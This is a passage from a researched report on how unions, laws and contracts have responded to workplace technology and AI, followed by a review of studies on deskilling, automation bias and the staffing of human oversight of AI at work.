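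Executives said San Francisco's law regulating video display terminals (VDTs) could cost companies as much as $85 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mayor Signs Bill Regulating VDTs*, Mayor Art Agnos signed it only after pushing labor and business leaders to reach a compromise that gave firms four years to comply instead of two. A judge struck down the ordinance three weeks after it took effect. *VDT Law Fails*, a *Processed World* magazine article reposted online in 2010, says the judge thought only the state had the power to regulate workplace safety. Business groups had already defeated a similar law in Suffolk County, New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VDT Safety Rules Backed by S.F. Board* (1990).

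A European law from the same year, Directive 90/270/EEC, did much better. It requires employers to assess each workstation, offer eye tests, plan breaks or changes of activity, and train workers before they start screen work. It also forbids employers to monitor workers through software without their knowledge. The European Commission proposed it as part of a package of workplace safety laws, after unions in several countries had spent years bargaining for breaks and eye tests.

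One clause of the directive helps slow learners directly by requiring software to be easy to use and, where appropriate, adaptable to the user's knowledge or experience. But the complaints behind these rules were mostly about health and came from people who already used computers. None of the rules seems to have slowed the spread of computers much.

### Hollywood

Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. According to Michigan Public (2023), their union, the Writers Guild of America, said 99 percent of its members voted for the contract that ended the strike. Under the contract, studios may not use AI to write or rewrite scripts. AI-generated text also doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't produce a first draft with a chatbot and then pay a writer the lower rate for adapting it. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require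 them to.

The writers were not slow adopters, since ChatGPT was only five months old when they went on strike and few people in any profession had used it much. They had a scarce skill, a strong union and the ability to stop production. The ban on compulsory AI use protects the slow adopters among them, but it doesn't stop a studio from preferring a writer who turns in scripts faster with AI's help.

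Actors had even less to adapt to, since a studio can scan an actor's face and voice without the actor learning anything. In 2023 their union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and to pay for it. Only 78 percent of voters approved the contract, and some opponents thought its AI terms were too weak.

The writers have since approved a new contract that runs until May 2030, with 90 percent of the 4,738 members who voted in favor, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). Screen Daily reports that the contract keeps the protections from 2023 and requires studios to notify the guild if they license writers' work to train AI. The guild can then ask to discuss the license and payment for the writers, but this doesn't guarantee them any money. The guild's statement mentions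 a shrinking industry and soaring healthcare costs, so the writers probably had less bargaining power than in 2023 and more urgent priorities.

### The ports

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, stopped work for three days in October 2024 and won a 62 percent pay rise over six years. The union and port employers postponed the question of automation and settled it in January 2025. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and lets ports install semi-automated equipment only if they guarantee jobs alongside it.

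A three-day strike worked because ships have few other places to unload. Donald Trump, then president-elect, also publicly took the union's side in December 2024. Again, the pressure did not come from slow adopters, since an automated crane needs no driver and learning new equipment quickly would not save a crane driver's job.

The contract slows deployment and raises pay. It mostly benefits people who already have these jobs, while companies that ship goods, and eventually their customers, bear much of the cost.

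### California's limits on automated bosses

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act," which would have regulated how employers use AI to hire, promote, discipline and fire people. HR Dive reports that Newsom shared the concern behind the bill but objected that it would require notices from businesses "using even the most innocuous tools."

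In February 2026 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and its California branch told Governor Newsom that AI laws would affect their support if he ran for president. They backed nine bills. By September 30, his last day to act, he had signed seven and vetoed two, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

SB 947, the successor to the vetoed act, is among the seven and takes effect on July 1, 2027. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes its rules. An employer may not fire or discipline anyone solely because of what software recommends. An employer that relies mainly on the software must have a person check the recommendation against other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews, and can't act on it if that evidence doesn't support it. The employer must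 also notify the employee that it relied mainly on software and name a person to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data the software used.

The word "mainly" matters a great deal. A call center manager who fires an agent because software gave the agent low scores has to do all this. A manager who says the scores were one factor among several may not have to, and the agent would find it hard to prove that they were the main reason.

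Legislators also removed the bill's strongest parts. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026) reports that they cut an appeals process, workers' right to sue to make an employer comply, and coverage of contractors. The state's Labor Commissioner now handles enforcement and can impose a $500 penalty. Suppose a proper review takes a manager two hours and costs the firm $120. If the penalty were the only risk, skipping the review would be cheaper unless the chance of getting caught was above 24 percent. The commissioner can also order a firm to reinstate a worker, which makes skipping the review riskier.

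The Teamsters, a union best known for representing truck drivers, co-sponsored the bill with the state union federation. The bill protects workers evaluated by software, whether they use AI a lot or not at all. Johnson quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. Another of the new laws, AB 1883, forbids employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions.

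It's hard to know how much the unions' threat mattered. SB 947 leaves out hiring and promotion, which makes it narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed and easier to sign. Public opinion probably mattered too. In the same month, Newsom signed laws on data centers and more than a dozen on protecting children from technology, none of them among the unions' nine. According to Lost Coast Outpost, a Pew poll found that job loss is Americans' main reason for worrying about AI.

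Both vetoed bills concerned healthcare. One would have stopped employers from replacing mental health workers with AI. The other would have protected healthcare workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI system's recommendation. Newsom did sign AB 1979, which leaves clinical decisions to licensed professionals. So a California nurse may have the final say over an AI system without the vetoed bill's extra protection if her manager retaliates because she overrules it too often.

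### Reporting layoffs caused by AI

Another new California law, SB 951, requires employers to say when AI causes a mass layoff. The state already required 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but the notice didn't have to mention AI. The bill's successive versions, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), show how much the unions gave up to get it passed.

| Subject | Early draft | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
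| Layoffs that need notice | AI-related layoffs of 25 workers, or 25 percent of the workforce if that is fewer | Large layoffs that already needed notice |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 60 days, as before |
| Content of the notice | Not only layoffs but also an end to hiring because of AI | Which job functions AI or other automation will take over, if it caused the layoff in whole or in substantial part |
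| Chance to move to another job | First bid on other positions at employers with more than 100 workers | None |
| AI's effects on hiring | Employers report to the state when they stop hiring | The state reports to the legislature by January 2028 |

The hiring notice may be the most important loss. A July 2026 analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version that still required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. In US payroll records, the shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, so a law that counts only layoffs will miss most of it.

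Even the layoff figures will depend on employers' explanations. New York added a question about AI and automation to its layoff form in March 2025, and for months no company answered yes, though companies often blame AI when they announce job cuts. An executive may mention AI to investors but leave it off a government form that could cause legal trouble.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. The bill has the same weakness, but asking the same questions in every state would at least make the answers comparable.

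These laws do not slow deployment or train anyone, but they could help settle how much job loss AI causes. The answer would strengthen or weaken the case for doing more.

### Requiring a human operator

Some laws go further and require a person to do the work or be present while a machine does it. Truck drivers have campaigned for such a law for years. In 2023 the California legislature passed a Teamsters-sponsored bill to require human safety drivers in heavy driverless trucks for at least five years. Technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reported. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

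California then moved the other way. On April 28, 2026, its DMV adopted rules that let companies test and deploy heavy driverless trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The Teamsters called the move "reckless" and argued that such a big change should go through the legislature. In August they sued the DMV (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026).

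In Colorado, the Teamsters approached two state senators, a Democrat and a Republican, about running a similar bill, one of the senators told The Sum & Substance (*As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation*). Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill in May 2025. He argued in his veto letter that it could hold back technology that might make roads safer, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* (2025).

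Legislators tried again in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) describes a bill that would have required someone with a commercial driver's license to sit in the truck, watch how it drove and step in if necessary. The requirement would have expired in 2031, after the state patrol had studied its effects on safety. The bill passed the House 59 to 4 and the Senate 27 to 8, above the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. But the Senate passed it just before the session ended, and Polis vetoed it on May 28, after legislators had gone home.

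The requirement would have removed most of the financial reason to buy a driverless truck, because the owner would still pay a driver. This made it close to a temporary ban, and neither state's governor signed it. Supporters also argued for it on safety grounds, which probably helped it win Republican votes. The drivers were not slow to adapt, since no new skill would let them keep a job that no longer needs a driver.

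Drivers did better in Massachusetts, where they wanted to keep the law as it was. The governor had planned to allow driverless taxi services in an economic development bill. Wilkins (2026), citing the Boston Globe in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, reports that the governor dropped the provision after a state official met with labor leaders, including those of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig drivers. It took one meeting to block this new permission, while the Teamsters failed to get a new restriction after four bills. The comparison is rough, because taxis and trucks are different businesses and other people may have lobbied the governor too.

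California's laws for other occupations require a human but don't ban the use of AI. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists three that Newsom signed in September 2026. One requires public school employees and contractors to be people, another bars the California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and the third requires businesses to connect a customer to a human representative within 15 minutes of a request. Unions of teachers, faculty and communications workers sponsored the laws.

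These laws protect jobs from full replacement but leave employers free to employ fewer people and have each do more with AI. A customer service company could meet the 15-minute rule with a small team, as long as few customers ask for a person. Public schools and universities were also unlikely to replace all their teachers soon, so for now those two laws forbid something hardly anyone was doing.

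### The EU AI Act's duties to workers

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires organizations that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about AI for their work. This duty has applied since February 2025. Article 26 requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. That category includes most systems that screen job applicants, allocate tasks based on people's behavior, monitor performance or help decide promotions and dismissals.

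In 2023 the European Parliament voted to make employers consult workers' representatives with the aim of reaching an agreement, but the final AI Act requires employers only to inform them. German workers have had a stronger right since the 1970s. Employers there generally need the consent of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance.

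The duty to inform workers was due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, and the Parliament and national governments backed December 2, 2027, as the new date for systems used in employment. The Commission also proposed ending companies' AI literacy duty and having governments only encourage training.

The literacy duty is the only AI rule discussed here that directly concerns people who find AI hard to use. It came from legislators' amendments, not from a campaign by people struggling with AI. A company can meet it with a short online course, which may do little to increase AI use, given the mixed evidence on training.

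### Refusing to use AI

Workers can also resist AI without a union or a law, by not using it. Sellers of AI software sometimes describe this in alarming terms. In 2025, Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, published a survey of 1,600 American office workers and executives in which 31 percent of employees, including 41 percent of millennial and Generation Z employees, admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy.

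Writer's definition of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools or their output. Most people would use the word for deliberately breaking a system or feeding it false data. Writer's definition would also cover an accountant who does her job by ignoring a chatbot's summary because the last one was wrong. Writer sells help with introducing AI, so it has a commercial reason to make resistance look like an urgent problem.

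The age pattern is another reason to doubt that "sabotage" means being slow or afraid. Younger workers report more of it, even though they take up AI faster than older ones. They may refuse more often because their employers ask them to use AI more, or because they use it enough to know when it works badly. Either way, the survey is poor evidence that slow adopters are resisting AI.

Refusal affects deployment most when an employer depends on the people who refuse. A firm can work around one clerk in twelve who ignores a payroll tool, but if nine ignore it, the firm may have to change or drop it. Refusal on that scale usually takes some organization, and a contract can protect it, as the writers' contract does. The Californian healthcare workers whose bill on AI recommendations failed have less protection if they refuse alone.

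### Slowing AI, sharing its gains or training workers

Of the American rules, only the ports contract and Massachusetts' decision clearly slow deployment. The writers' contract restricts what studios do with AI but lets writers use it. SB 947 adds perhaps a few hours of work to some dismissals, a small burden for most firms, but it could persuade some not to rely on software for these decisions at all.

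Few rules share the gains from AI with workers. The dockworkers got a large raise, but the two sides agreed on it before they settled automation. A proposal in Washington, DC, comes closer. *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill from November that would allow driverless taxis, with up to 200 vehicles per company, and give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively. The bill doesn't guarantee drivers any money, but it would let them negotiate for it. Their bargaining power would shrink as robotaxis replaced them.

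Training is even rarer in American rules. The Norwegian agreements and the European directive on screens both included it, and the literacy duty is a weak version of the same idea. As the unions describe them, none of the California laws they won in September requires employers to train anyone to use AI. The unions that pushed for these laws represent people who want to keep doing work they are already good at, so they ask for limits on replacement and monitoring. Slow adopters have no organization of their own. They are spread across occupations and employers, and many, such as secretaries in small offices, have no union.

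Giving workers a say does not necessarily slow AI adoption. In Henseke's European data, people in exposed jobs used AI more where their employer consulted them. Rules that require employers to consult staff before installing a system, like the Norwegian agreements, might therefore speed up adoption among people who would otherwise hold back. But workplaces that consult their staff may also be better run in other ways, which could explain the link.

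Nobody has measured the effect of any of these AI rules on deployment. SB 947 would be a good test because it takes effect on a known date in one state. Researchers could ask companies with offices in California and elsewhere how often they use software to decide on dismissals before and after July 2027. If the share falls in California and not in the other offices, the law slowed deployment. If the share stays the same, researchers would need to look at how many of the software's recommendations managers rejected on review. Some companies may also apply the California procedure everywhere, which would hide part of the effect. The law may not last long enough to be studied. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and San Francisco's screen ordinance lasted only three weeks after taking effect.

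## Whether relying on AI erodes the skill to check it

California's new rules on automated dismissals protect workers only if the person who checks the software's recommendation can tell when it is wrong. Relying on AI could undermine that check in three ways. People may lose the skill (deskilling). They may never acquire it, because AI did the work that would have taught them. Or they may have the skill but not use it because they trust the machine (automation bias).

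Each problem needs a different remedy. A doctor who is out of practice needs practice, a trainee who never learned needs different training, and a clerk who approves everything may just need more time. But one problem can lead to another. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the result of repeated automation bias. The skill wears away even if each decision to leave a task to the machine is sensible.

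Until recently, researchers had mostly collected opinions on the subject. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, searched the medical literature systematically and kept 22 articles, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces.

### Doctors who lost, or did not lose, their touch

The first direct measurement came from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The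 study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterward, working without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

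But the clinics had also become much busier, doing nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before, because Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022 and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Hurried doctors might find fewer growths, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which sums up the published objections, adds that neither the number of adenomas per patient nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. These results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, although less attentive doctors might still notice the most dangerous growths and miss small ones.

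In the same months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is below the rate before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think AI may have made up for only part of a loss it had caused, but a busier clinic with different patients could have produced the same figures.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors could still do the work but were paying less attention, and their performance might recover once they stopped expecting help.

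A Norwegian trial supports this more hopeful reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

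| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The less experienced doctors improved while they had it. Their figure was higher afterward mostly because the three who had found growths least often at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. The Norwegian results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the two studies counted different kinds of growths.

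Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, since they gained nothing from it. The less experienced group was still learning during the nearly two years before the last phase, which could hide some loss of skill.

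Hospital staff's accounts are more worrying than the Norwegian figures. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15 percent faster, but one worker who used to draft three or four plans by hand before choosing often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans, said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

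The researchers did not measure anyone's skill before the software arrived. In an informal workshop exercise, they asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. The staff also discussed their fears about AI with the researchers throughout the year, which may have made them notice or exaggerate a decline. Because the researchers watched the staff work, the study is better evidence of how people's habits change than of how much skill they lost.

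Some staff found ways to keep in practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before seeing it, with a coffee for the closest guess. The bet takes little time and makes people form their own view first, which is probably the most important part of checking.

### Programmers who never learned

AI can also prevent people from learning a skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half got a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. All of the programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz without AI.

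The AI group scored about 50 percent on average, and the group without AI scored between 65 and 67 percent, depending on whether the figures come from the paper or Anthropic's summary. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most to check an AI system's work. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them, while those with AI typically ran into one.

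Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from AI, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
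| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The whole loss came from the other 12, who averaged about 33 percent. Two users could hand in identical code written by the same assistant even if only one of them had asked why it worked.

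The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Someone curious enough to ask how the code works would probably learn more whether or not they used AI. Participants also had little reason to remember a library they might never use again, and one quiz at the end of an hour is weak evidence about learning over months. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from coding agents, which leave people even less to do than a chat assistant does.

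A larger set of experiments found a similar pattern with a skill people already had. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 percent of those and the others 74 percent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71 percent for the AI group and 77 percent for the others.

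In that second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and those people solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, and the people who asked for answers also skipped more problems, so their effort seems to have dropped along with their accuracy. Participants had no money at stake, and someone whose pay depends on the result might try harder.

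*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Their later skill depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

Not every experiment found harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant did no worse in a follow-up without it, and less educated participants did modestly better. The follow-up came right away and used the same problem, so it may have measured what they remembered. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors,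 but the study compared only six doctors. Detection software may teach more than a chatbot that gives answers, because it marks a growth while the trainee is looking at the same image.

An employer could influence how people use AI by choosing a tool that asks for the user's own attempt, or gives hints, before showing an answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that hold back answers can prevent skill loss, but researchers had not yet shown that people who use them learn more than people without AI. Someone with a deadline may also switch to a tool that gives the answer.

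### People who trust the machine too much

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A payroll clerk might approve a wrong tax code that the software suggested, or overlook one because no warning appeared. The second mistake is harder to study in an ordinary office because there is no record of the missing warning.

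Job experience seems to help people resist wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery) where there was none. Without AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable. With the AI's false alarms, that share fell to 23 percent for inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 percent for very experienced ones. For moderately experienced readers, it fell from 60 to 47 percent.

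The two groups were equally good at these scans on their own, so the difference probably came from how much they trusted their own judgment over the machine's, though 30 readings per group is limited evidence for that. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that other research also finds junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. In one study it cites, 223 health professionals were far more likely to make the right decision with correct AI advice, but did worse with wrong advice than with none.

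Training people about AI may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had received AI literacy training. The Boston consultants who took a course on writing prompts also did no better at spotting GPT-4's mistake. Both results suggest that the EU's requirement to train staff about AI will do little for oversight unless the training includes practice at catching errors.

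People can also trust AI too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. If a good checker improves on the machine's work, these physicians mostly made it worse. A test of checking skill should therefore count the correct answers people reject as well as the errors they catch.

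### Whether fast or slow adopters check better

People who expect AI to erode oversight would expect slow adopters to be better at checking it. Slow adopters still do the work by hand, which maintains the skill that Bainbridge feared operators would lose, and they have not spent months approving AI output. The experiments give this view some support, since the people who relied on AI for answers did worst without it.

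But people who avoid AI may be different to begin with. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 37 people who had access to the AI assistant said they never used it. They solved 89 percent of the final problems, while the control group, which also worked without AI, solved 77 percent. Avoiding AI therefore cannot explain the 12-point gap. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though their scores on an easy test beforehand were not significantly different. Likewise, an accountant who ignores a new AI tool might be good at checking its work because she was always careful.

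The case for fast adopters is that they learn where the tool fails. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 invoices, 25 of which involve foreign tax. Ten of the 100 are wrong, and 8 of those involve foreign tax. A frequent user knows this pattern, but her bookkeeping skills have weakened, so she catches only 60 percent of the errors in the invoices she checks. A slow adopter catches 90 percent but doesn't know which invoices are most likely to be wrong.

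| Invoices each has time to check | Errors the frequent user catches | Errors the slow adopter catches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

With these numbers, the frequent user is the better checker when time is short, and the slow adopter is better when there is time to check more than about 60 invoices. The frequent user knows the tool well enough to choose which invoices to check, while the slow adopter knows the work and is better at judging the ones she checks. The better checker in the same office could therefore change between a quiet month and year-end, depending on how much time the employer allows.

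People often learn where a tool fails only if they find out about its mistakes, and a clerk may never learn that an invoice she approved was wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI had sped them up. New versions of a model may also fail in different places, so a frequent user can end up checking where the old version failed.

Some radiation specialists seemed to know both the job and the AI tool. Ehsan and colleagues report that veterans ignored the AI's plan for patients with unusual anatomy, while less experienced staff sometimes felt safe even in complex cases. This fits the idea that the best checker learned the job before the tool, but the veterans' advantage may come entirely from knowing the job.

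There is almost no evidence on age itself. Older workers use AI less and usually have more experience, so the aneurysm results suggest that many of them would check well in work they know. But experience did not protect everyone. The Polish doctors were among the most experienced people in these studies, and programmers with seven or more years of experience also scored lower on the quiz with AI than without. Long experience seems to help people reject bad advice on familiar work more than it helps them learn something new while AI is doing it. Slow adopters who are young and new to the job don't have that experience to draw on.

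### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies compares the checking skills of fast and slow adopters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers could measure AI's effects on learning with existing instruments, and an employer with a few hundred clerks could run a suitable test.

At the start, every clerk would check a stack of AI-drafted documents with planted errors and do a similar task by hand. The researchers would record who already used AI and when they started. They would then randomly assign the clerks to work without AI for a year, to use it freely, or to use it four days a week and work by hand on the fifth. At the end of the year, everyone would check new stacks, one in a hurry and one with plenty of time, and repeat the task by hand. The researchers would then remove the tool and test the clerks again a month later to see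 whether any loss was temporary, as the Norwegian results suggest.

If AI erodes the skill, people who used it freely should do worse by hand than people without it, and still do worse a month later. If they only trust the AI too much, they should do as well by hand but miss more planted errors. If familiarity with the tool helps more than lost practice hurts, they should catch more errors than people without AI, especially when rushed. New recruits would need a separate comparison, because they have little skill to lose and might never build it.

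The random assignment would also show how much checking skill depends on the person. If clerks who had taken up AI early still checked better than their slower colleagues after a year without it, the difference would come from who they are, and pushing the slower clerks to use AI would not make them better at checking.

If individual scores vary by about 20 percentage points, the researchers would need about 63 people in each of the three groups to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between a group that catches 60 percent of the errors and one that catches 70 percent. Persuading 190 clerks to take part may be harder than finding them. Some of METR's programmers refused to work without AI even on half of their tasks, so the fastest adopters would be the most likely to drop out.

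## Who is left to oversee AI at work

A clerk who can spot every error planted in a test still can't protect anyone if she has no time to check the AI's work or if her manager can overrule her. Effective oversight therefore depends on staffing as well as skill, and the EU tried to write this into law in its AI Act.

### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that makes a high-risk AI system and the employer that uses it. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately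 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border control.

The employer chooses the overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must have "the necessary competence, training and authority," and support. Employers are otherwise largely free to organize the work. Article 26 does not limit how many cases one person may check, set a minimum time per case or specify what share of errors a reviewer should catch. A firm might therefore think it has complied once it has named somebody. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough.

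Companies have until December 2027 to do better, because the delay for systems used in employment has become law. The same amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, gives systems built into products such as medical devices until August 2028, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amendment, employers must support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure it.

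### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Rules like these may require something people can't do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to evade, because an agency can have someone approve every decision without looking at it. California's new law on dismissals partly avoids this by requiring a check against other evidence.

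Giving overseers discretion does not solve the problem either. Police in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the software recommended releasing. Green also objects that a weak check can do harm by making a bad system look safe. Agencies then adopt software they would otherwise have rejected, and junior staff take the blame for its mistakes.

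Much of this evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check when the decision is due, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A payroll clerk can recalculate a paycheck, so she has a much better chance of catching an error. Green also cites a study of a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reply that oversight fails when employers treat it as something that happens by itself. They want employers to assign and train overseers and give them enough time, and they want several layers of oversight. For example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report as it comes in, an engineer looks for patterns across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer checks whether the hospital follows the law. One tired reviewer would then not be the only safeguard. Nobody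 has yet shown that this design catches more errors than the arrangements Green criticized.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a stricter test than the EU's, from researchers who think an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers the first two fairly well, but it barely addresses the situation of a clerk whose bonus depends on how many cases she approves.

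Green would require an agency to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision and that its overseers can do their job, and then to get public approval. Private firms don't have a public that could give such approval, but a works council, where one exists, could demand the same evidence. Such a demand seems more useful than another rule requiring human oversight, because an employer would have to test its reviewers before relying on them.

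### Why firms might stop training experts

Even an employer that takes oversight seriously has to find people who know the work. Juniors usually learn by doing routine tasks, such as reviewing simple contracts or reconciling accounts. AI now does much of this work, which may be one reason employers are hiring fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI. When employers hire fewer juniors, fewer people have the experience to replace retiring seniors several years later. Each firm can save money by hiring experienced staff from its competitors instead of hiring juniors, but this stops working once most firms do it.

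The economist Gary Becker explained why firms are reluctant to pay for general training: rivals can hire the person afterward. Juniors got around this problem by doing routine work that covered the cost of their training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. If AI does the review, the firm loses that income but still has to train its junior lawyers.

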